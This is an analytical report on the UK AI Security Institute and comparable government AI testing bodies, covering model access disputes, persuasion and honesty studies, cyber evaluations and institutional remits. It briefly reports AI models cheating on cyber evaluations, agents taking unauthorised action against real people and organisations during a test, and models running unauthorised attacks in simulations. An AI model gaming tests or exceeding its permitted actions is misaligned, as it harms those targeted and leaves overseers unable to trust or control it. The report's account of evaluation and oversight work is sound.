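The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That November, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

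The institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026, the UK government broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, under its *Machinery of Government changes*.

The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 (AI Security Institute blog). By mid-2026 it had more than 100, from companies, universities and non-profits, and its policy staff included people from Downing Street and the security services (AI Security Institute staff page). The institute describes itself in a job advert as the "world's largest and best-funded team" working on advanced AI risks (AI Security Institute, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*). The advert is meant to attract recruits, but the institute certainly has far more staff than FHI ever had.

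In October 2026 the government announced £120 million for the institute, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. That is more than UKRI promised the Alan Turing Institute for five years, though the two sums may cover different periods. The AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers. By February 2026 it and its partners had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects for a programme on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

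The institute's leaders have changed often. Oliver Ilott was director in November 2024, and Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director at the end of 2025. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors by November 2026. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left by October 2026 to co-found another organisation. This turnover could disrupt long projects, although the institute has kept testing the same main risks.

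### Access to unreleased models

No law requires companies to let the institute test their models, so testing depends on agreement, and for most of the institute's history this has worked well. Ilott and Leung write in *Our First Year* that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year and worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

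The arrangement broke down that September. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government.

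A delay of 17 days could easily use up all the time between a company finishing a model and releasing it, in which case the institute would be testing a model that the public already had. The episode also showed that good relations with the companies are not enough, because another government can ask them to stop cooperating.

### Whether the teams combine disciplines

Ilott and Leung describe three kinds of test. In automated tests, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick indication of what it can do. In red-teaming, threat experts probe the model in realistic scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, people such as novices or computer science students attempt a task with AI so that researchers can measure how much it helps them.

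Uplift studies estimate how much a model would help an amateur, which is the hardest part of the release decision. They need several disciplines, and a mistake in any of them makes the result misleading. A biologist has to design a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, a behavioural scientist has to choose suitable participants and a fair comparison, and a machine-learning specialist has to make sure the model is performing at its best.

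The institute seems to organise its staff by risk or technical problem more than by discipline. The labels on its blog include Chem-Bio, Human Influence, Red Team, Control and Model Transparency, and the job advert mentions a team for cyber and autonomous systems. A biologist and a programmer can therefore work on the same team, which avoids the mistake the Premature Birth Center made when it grouped people by method. But silos can form between risks that overlap, as when a fraudster uses AI both to deceive people and to break into their accounts. The institute has at least considered this overlap, since it has published a framework for testing misuse in fraud and cybercrime. Blog labels are a rough guide to who works with whom, and a co-authorship analysis like the one proposed earlier for AI institutes would be more reliable.

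Some of the institute's work is closer to borrowing from other disciplines than to integrating them. It has published several papers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers already wrote such arguments for nuclear plants and railways. Applying them to AI becomes integrated work only where AI differs from those systems in ways that require changing the method, for instance because a model might behave differently during testing.

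The institute also lacks risk thresholds, which only politicians can set. In 2026 it released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running while the results are uncertain and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. The tool helps decide how many trials to run, but not what rate of dangerous answers is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the absence of defined harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the UK's system. Until the government defines these, the institute can measure a risk precisely without anyone knowing whether it is too high.

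### The persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the institute's largest studies, tested whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment groups then talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and everyone gave a final rating. The effect is the difference in average final rating between people who had the conversation and similar people who did not.

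The team wanted to know what makes a model persuasive, so they varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant:

| What changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | About 1.6 points more |
| Personal information about the participant | About 0.4 points more |
| Extra training in persuasion | Up to 51 per cent more |
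| Instructions on how to persuade | Up to 27 per cent more |

The percentages are relative, so if a model moves opinion by 8 points, a 51 per cent increase would take it to about 12. Personal information made little difference, though many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its message to each voter. The models were more persuasive when they put more factual claims into the conversation.

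The team used language models to check 466,769 claims and found that the more persuasive models were often less accurate. When they combined the most persuasive methods, opinion moved by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed, but about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. In follow-up surveys a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change remained.

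This study passes the removal question. The team could not have measured changes in opinion reliably without specialists in survey experiments. Without machine-learning engineers, it could have tested only the models that companies sold, and would not have learned how much extra training matters. The result on accuracy needed both groups because it compares the engineers' changes with the participants' beliefs and the models' statements to them.

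One contributor, Kobi Hackenburg, worked at the institute while he was a doctoral student at Oxford, much like the students who combined disciplines at the Biotech Center. Others at the institute included its research director, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, and Sid Black, a machine-learning engineer. The outside authors included the political scientist Helen Margetts and the psychologists Ben Tappin and David Rand. A national computing facility, Isambard-AI, supplied processing power, and the survey company Prolific helped with data collection. The institute therefore did not have to employ specialists in every discipline, and it could pay for a far larger experiment than most university departments could afford.

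The quality is also good. *Science* published the study in December 2025, and the sample was large enough to detect small differences. The study's main weakness is that participants were paid and had agreed to take part. Outside an experiment, a voter can close the window as soon as a chatbot starts arguing about politics, so a real campaign may have a smaller effect than the study measured.

It is less clear who has used the results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites the study and extends the comparison to expert human persuaders. This shows the work was useful for further research, but not that a developer or an election regulator changed anything in response.

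### RealityTest

In June 2026, the institute's Human Influence team published RealityTest, a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The institute argues that people who don't know they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely, trust its advice too much or become easier to manipulate.

The benchmark covers text and speech in five languages and is based on how real users try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. This makes it harder to construct than a list of direct questions. A programmer writing the test alone might ask only "Are you an AI?", while a suspicious user might ask where the speaker grew up, or tell a joke and judge the response. A system could answer the direct question honestly and still make up an answer about where it grew up.

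RealityTest therefore appears to satisfy the second of the reader's questions proposed earlier, whether one discipline's findings changed another's method. The testers used research on how people ask about identity to decide what to ask the models. Testing in speech and several languages also requires knowledge that a specialist in text-based English models might lack. The team took a similar approach in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. That study found that how users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is.

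The benchmark measures what a model answers, which is only part of the problem the institute describes. A user might never ask, or might not believe an honest answer. To find out whether honest answers protect people, researchers would need to give them to some participants and not others, then compare how much private information each group revealed. Still, a developer could use RealityTest to find dishonest answers before release, and a government that required AI systems to identify themselves could use it to check whether they did. The benchmark was six months old in December 2026, so it is too early to say much about its influence.

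### Cyber evaluations

The institute's most prominent results come from more specialised work. Its cyber evaluators test whether models can attack simulated computer networks. This takes great expertise in computer security and machine learning, but it doesn't depend on psychology, law or economics the way the persuasion study depends on survey methods.

Results on the institute's simulated cyberattacks changed quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, reported that both of these OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without help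 in every run they completed. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

The conditions favoured the attackers. Nobody was actively defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models have advanced attacking skills, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed against a company whose security staff were watching. Estimating the likely damage would require experts from other disciplines, including economists to value the losses and criminologists to judge who would attempt an attack.

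The institute has found other problems with its measurements. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low limit can make a model look safer than it is. Publishing these findings helps others interpret the institute's scores, but the findings also mean that small differences between models deserve little weight.

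A more serious problem arose in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way and tightened its test security. It deserves credit for its openness. But the institute advises others on controlling AI and failed to contain the models in its own test, so outsiders have good reason to ask who checks its procedures.

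### Who has acted on the findings

The best evidence that the institute has influenced safeguards comes from the companies. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes working with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but their source is a government annual report, so this isn't independent confirmation.

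Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed some of it in September 2025. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that a flaw found by government testers led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* reports engineering fixes at OpenAI. Both companies benefit from appearing to take safety seriously, so their accounts aren't neutral either. But the accounts are still some evidence, because the companies knew what they had changed and admitting to a serious flaw is mildly embarrassing.

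The institute seems to have had less effect on risk ratings. It says its December cyber result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale. A second opinion is valuable, especially when a company may be tempted to choose a lower rating, but in this case it did not change the rating.

Ministers have used the findings in public warnings. In an open letter on 15 April 2026, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) connects the letter with the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattack than any model it had tested before. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle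 powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that the evaluation had also attracted interest from other governments. Mythos was already in the news, so ministers might have written to businesses without the institute's tests, but the tests gave them evidence that didn't come from the company selling the model.

A clearer case came in November, when De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

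Burnham said the intervention had come from the institute, but also from conversations with other leaders and with AI companies. He had received the letter only the day before and had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, so the letter probably did not lead to the principles, though the institute's earlier advice may have contributed to them. The principles are a starting point for international talks next year and don't yet oblige developers to do anything.

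### Inspect

The institute's most widely used product may be Inspect, software it released for free in 2024. Inspect lets researchers test language models without writing the whole testing system themselves. They can give a model tools, hold a conversation of several turns with it and have another model mark its answers. The institute later added dozens of ready-made tests, and in June 2026 it released more of its engineering software.

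Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that other governments and some leading developers were already using Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri now list several national institutes and independent evaluators among its users. METR, an independent American evaluator, moved to Inspect from Vivaria, a system it had built itself. This is one of the more convincing endorsements, because an organisation with a working tool has little reason to switch unless the new one is better or easier to maintain.

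Like survival analysis, Inspect passes the test of use without being especially interdisciplinary. It is good software engineering applied to a common problem. But it can make joint work easier, since a biologist who wants to test a model no longer needs a programmer to build everything from scratch. However, if most evaluators use Inspect, an error in it could affect all of their results at once. Amlin had a similar worry about insurers relying on the same catastrophe models.

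### Objections to the institute's position

Critics mainly object that the institute depends on companies' goodwill. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. The government had also promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), reports that two years later the government had not introduced legislation on this.

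Defenders can reply that voluntary access has worked for most of three years, and that companies may share more with a research partner than with an inspector. The MPs' committee accepts that voluntary cooperation made the institute's "invaluable work" possible. It also notes that most leading developers are based in the US or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company might then release it elsewhere first. A legal power would therefore help most if other large markets adopted similar rules. Even without them, it would help because a company that wanted to cooperate could point to a legal duty if another government asked it to stop.

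The institute's close ties to AI companies are a related concern. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, and Irving had also worked in the industry. The institute has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and has published joint work with Anthropic. Staff could hesitate to criticise a company if they may want a job there or need access to its next model.

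The institute's publications suggest this hasn't silenced it. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and it publicly named Mythos 5 in the investigation of its own incident. People who have built advanced models are also better at testing them. But the institute keeps some results secret because they contain sensitive material. That is reasonable when a result could help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the published findings are typical.

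The institute also can't stop a release. Ilott and Leung present this as a division of labour, in which the institute supplies evidence and governments decide whether to intervene. They say its tests are not "government safety certificates". This division would make sense if the government could act on the evidence, but the MPs' committee lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as another of its ten gaps. In October Narayan told companies not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks. If a company ignored him, the institute could only publish its disagreement or advise ministers in private.

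### Whether the change of name narrowed its work

When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the government said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. Critics who share Silva and Oduro's view of what counts as serious harm think this excluded many of the people AI already affects. It also gave researchers in AI ethics less reason to join.

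In a 2025 letter to Parliament, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, defended a fairly broad idea of security, writing that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute has continued to study loss of control. It has also treated security as more than hacking and weapons, publishing work on chatbots and voters, office productivity and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

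No title or summary on the institute's blog up to late October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination by AI systems, either before or after the change of name. The new name therefore seems to have confirmed an existing priority more than it redirected the research. Critics could still reasonably say that the institute was too narrow from the beginning. Some existing studies would be fairly easy to broaden. The persuasion team, for example, could examine whether models mislead some groups of voters more than others.

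### Scrutiny by Parliament

Parliament has begun to examine the institute. On 4 September 2026, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient. Three days later, in a letter to de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

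De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October, the same afternoon as former employees of AI companies and representatives of four major developers, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). This was the first hearing of a long-term inquiry. In its November report, the committee calls the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise and wants the government to protect and strengthen the institute's access to models and talent.

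The MPs' praise carries some weight, since they were willing to criticise both the institute and the government. But they were examining the country's laws and safeguards. They did not check whether the institute's tests were accurate, whether its teams worked well together or whether £120 million would achieve more elsewhere.

A proper evaluation of the research would need reviewers with security clearance, because so many results are secret. They could randomly sample published and unpublished tests, repeat some, and ask the developers what they changed in response to the results. The institute already runs some tests jointly with its American counterpart, including one of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. If the two bodies sometimes tested the same model separately before comparing results, they would learn how much their conclusions depend on who does the testing.

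## How other governments have organised their AI safety institutes

The US institute has about an eighth of the UK institute's budget and has changed its name twice since 2024. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards for industry. Other governments have put their institutes in an industry department, a university or a regulator, and the host affects which disciplines work together.

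| Institute | Host | How it gets research done | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Standards agency | Its own technical staff | Open, with an acting director |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Mostly grants to academics | Funding planned until 2029 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Government IT agency | A small secretariat that coordinates ministries | Open, with guidance for companies |
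| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | University researchers | Open, and active in the international network |
| European AI Office | European Commission | Officials and outside experts | Able to fine developers since August |

### A standards agency

NIST employs many measurement specialists, and this shows in the American centre's publications. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* describes a report on using statistical models to interpret AI test scores. According to NIST, testers often rely on unstated assumptions and confuse different measures of performance.

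Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its score on those questions is exactly 80 per cent. But if the questions are a sample of everything people might ask on the subject, the score has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The exact score is enough to rank two models on one test, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs the margin of error too, because users will ask other questions.

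The report combines statistics with machine learning, but this is close to borrowing because the statistical methods were already common in other sciences. The centre also uses construct validity, an idea from psychological testing. In a list of open questions about measurement, NIST notes that a test of "mathematical reasoning" may really measure accuracy on a set of maths problems. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with intelligence tests, and an institute staffed only by programmers might take longer to notice it.

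It is harder to show that anyone has used this work. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026, and researchers at Princeton University sent their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). This shows that outsiders took the draft seriously, but it doesn't show that they changed their own tests. An agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, may lead to better evidence. NIST says the centre will support evaluation when agencies obtain AI through a service called USAi. If officials rejected a model because of a test, that would clearly show that the work had been used.

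### Grants to academics

Canada announced its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Much of the research goes through CIFAR, a research charity that gives grants to academics, while the National Research Council runs projects for the government. This lets Canada draw on many disciplines without hiring anyone permanently, but researchers stay in their own departments, where they have the usual reasons to work separately. Members of the American sustainability institutes described earlier complained that seed grants had gone to projects that were interdisciplinary in name only.

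One of CIFAR's first large projects under the programme, announced in 2025, seems better designed than that. Its goal is to build a free tool to help courts deal with AI-generated fake evidence. Ebrahim Bagheri, a computer scientist, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer who also works in computer science, lead the project.

The project needs both programmers and lawyers. If 1 in 100 exhibits were fake, and a detector caught 95 per cent of the fakes but also flagged 5 per cent of genuine exhibits, only about one in six flagged exhibits would be fake. A programmer might still be proud of the detector, but a lawyer would see that a judge can't exclude an exhibit just because it was flagged. They would have to work out together what the detector should report and what a court may do with that report. The grant runs for only two years, so courts have had little opportunity to use the results.

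### Coordination across ministries

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also works on cybersecurity. Officials from many ministries help direct the institute. This should help its advice reach people who can act on it, but involving many ministries doesn't necessarily bring in many disciplines. If a document has to satisfy every ministry, it may also contain little that any of them would dispute.

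Japan AISI has published a framework for responding to incidents involving AI systems, such as an unexpected failure that disrupts a business. Its intended readers include chief AI officers, security response teams and policymakers. According to Japan AISI's summary, the framework sets out why organisations need to prepare and what they should consider, rather than listing best practices.

Most of the framework's basic approach comes from computer security, where incident response is well established. The framework would become more integrated where AI requires a different approach. For example, a security team can usually repair a faulty program and check that the fault is gone, but it may be unable to make an AI agent repeat the behaviour that caused the trouble. There is little public evidence that companies have adopted the framework, but its advice is so general that adoption would be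 hard to detect.

The American centre has also issued incident guidance, although its host and purpose are very different. What these institutes study may depend more on new problems than on how they are organised.

### A regulator

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and evaluate models itself.

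The EU AI Office's most important publication is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which describes how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen outside experts led the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the copyright lawyer Alexander Peukert, and more than 1,000 organisations and individuals contributed. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. This layout is multidisciplinary rather than interdisciplinary, since the copyright chapter would be just as good without the safety chapter.

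The safety chapter is better integrated. It requires developers of the most advanced models to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, measure the risk and explain why it is acceptable. In the release decision, the developer must therefore settle the acceptable rate before claiming that it has run enough trials. Lawyers have to write a legal duty that engineers can test, and the engineers' evidence has to bear on that duty. But the developer proposes its own limit, so much depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a bad one.

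The code has by far the clearest evidence of use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Signing doesn't prove that a company changed its behaviour, since several already had similar safety policies. Companies also had a strong reason to sign, because the code offers a recognised way to comply with the law. The AI Office's powers therefore explain the code's use at least as much as the quality of its drafting does.

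### The international network

The institutes also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024), published in San Francisco on 21 November, describes the founding members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments and society understand the risks. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India has announced an institute but is not a member.

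In December 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK Government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, after a meeting in San Diego. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network now concentrates on the science of testing AI. Governments can cooperate on this even if they disagree about regulation.

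The network has no authority over its members or over companies. It publishes advice and runs joint tests. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* gives an early list of practices the members agreed on. The members continued this work after a later meeting in Seoul, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. In July, Singapore's institute put online *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers how to choose and run automated tests of language models.

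### What the joint tests found

The first joint test, in November 2024, was a small pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes on Meta's Llama 3.1. The second was much larger and examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, so the US was the only member missing. Australia did not yet have an institute and drew on researchers from bodies such as Data61, part of its national science agency.

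The testers gave two openly available models more than 6,000 newly translated requests in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The requests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. People and a language model marked the answers.

Safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the marking also varied, which makes the first finding harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 5 per cent of requests in both English and Telugu. If the automated marker catches 90 per cent of the dangerous answers in English but only 60 per cent in Telugu, and raises no false alarms, the model will look safer in Telugu, with a measured rate of 3 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent in English.

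The participants concluded that testers should adapt translations to the local culture, check the automated marker's instructions more thoroughly and give human markers clearer guidance. A literal translation of a request about an American tax form could be grammatical but not something a criminal in Kenya would ask. These are integrated results, because knowledge of the languages changed how the engineers should run the test. Singapore's institute deserves much of the credit as the lead organiser, and its university host probably made it easier to find suitable researchers.

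A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The US again did not take part. The organisers said they mainly wanted to understand problems with the methods, not to compare models. That was sensible for a test this immature, but it means the results don't show which agents were safest.

The July 2026 guidance covers the kind of testing these exercises examined, so members have probably used the results themselves. It is much less clear whether any developer has improved its safeguards in Telugu.

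Cooperation between governments is also fragile. The US request that American developers keep new models from the UK institute caused a dispute between two members of the same network. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request.

### How the American remit changed

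The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (May 2025) reported that a draft announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

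In a statement quoted by FedScoop, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's new main point of contact in the government for testing and research. By March 2026, NIST (2026) had presented the centre's five focus areas to an advisory committee. They included spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China.

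The centre's latest name followed the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. The order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

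The institute's research changed less than its name did in June 2025. Before then, it had drafted guidelines on AI misuse and studied the security of AI agents. It continued to work on agents afterwards, and in November 2026 it published draft guidance on uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

But it also took on work to promote AI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* aims both to make agents secure and to help people adopt them with confidence. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) describes a project to remove barriers to using agents in healthcare, finance and education. NIST says the consortium of outside organisations that used to advise the AI Safety Institute will now concentrate on innovation and adoption. Some of this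 would probably have happened under any president, because companies began to use agents widely in the same period.

The clearest change is in whose models the centre writes about. In December 2024 it published a test of OpenAI's o1 that it had run with the UK before the model's release. Most of the evaluations that NIST lists from after June 2025 are of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and Z.ai, though NIST also lists work with leading American developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre has agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it renegotiated earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. A reader of the centre's publications could still learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the American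 models that most Americans use.

An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing safety reports on certain systems. The centre has since released guidance on uplift and incidents, but guidance on how to test a model doesn't show how any particular American model performed.

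The centre has also lost some of its independence. The investigation describes a director who lasted only days in April, a successor who resigned after a few months, and staff who now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

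Other agencies also work on part of its subject. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to lead the work on deploying advanced models securely. These agencies are only required to consult NIST.

### Narrow and broad remits

Supporters of a narrow technical remit can point to the American centre's budget of $10 million a year. If each researcher costs $250,000, including equipment and support, that pays for 40 people. Forty people could test cyberattacks and biological risks properly, but if they also had to cover bias, jobs, privacy and children's safety, each subject would get only six or seven people. A narrow remit is also easier to defend when governments change. The American centre's work on weapons and hacking continued through two changes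 of name, and the international network kept all ten members after it limited itself to measurement.

The main argument for a broad remit is that tests influence what developers and buyers pay attention to. Civil rights groups made this point in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which praises the draft but asks NIST to expand it. They write that evaluation standards "define what gets measured". A housing agency that tests only for accuracy and security, for example, could buy a system for ranking applicants that discriminates against disabled people. The American mandate's emphasis on "demonstrable risks" has a similar drawback, because an institute may need to study a risk before anyone can demonstrate it.

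A supporter of the narrow remit could reply that equality and housing regulators should deal with discrimination. These regulators know the law better, but few have staff who can test an advanced model. A reasonable compromise is for a small institute to concentrate on a few severe risks and publish methods and software that other regulators can use. Canada's alternative is to use grants to support work on subjects that government staff can't cover. CIFAR's second large project, for example, studies how language models treat speakers of different dialects.

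An institute with a narrow remit can still need many disciplines. The UK institute's work shows that an uplift study addresses one question but needs biologists, behavioural scientists and programmers. A broad institute with separate teams for bias, security and jobs could easily be less integrated, for the same reason that the Premature Birth Center's four research areas became silos. The questions and teams a government chooses probably affect integration more than the number of risks in the mandate.

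### How far the comparison can go

Each design has only one clear example, so we can't separate the effect of the design from everything else about the country. The AI Office's code is well used, but the EU also has an AI law and a market that companies don't want to leave. Canada's academics have so far produced less that governments can use, but the country's institute is only two years old and spends about C$10 million a year. The UK spends roughly eight times as much as the US, which could explain much of the difference in what their institutes have published.

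The designs are also less distinct than the table suggests. The UK institute gives grants too, and Singapore's university researchers work on problems that governments chose. The American institute has had three mandates, or at least three descriptions of its mandate, since it opened, so its record is hard to attribute to a single design.

The network could learn more by giving several institutes the same model and the same question and letting each choose its own method. If it also recorded who worked on each test, readers could see whether mixed teams noticed problems that others missed. The multilingual exercise came fairly close to this, but its members had to follow a shared plan to compare languages, which made it harder to compare institutes.
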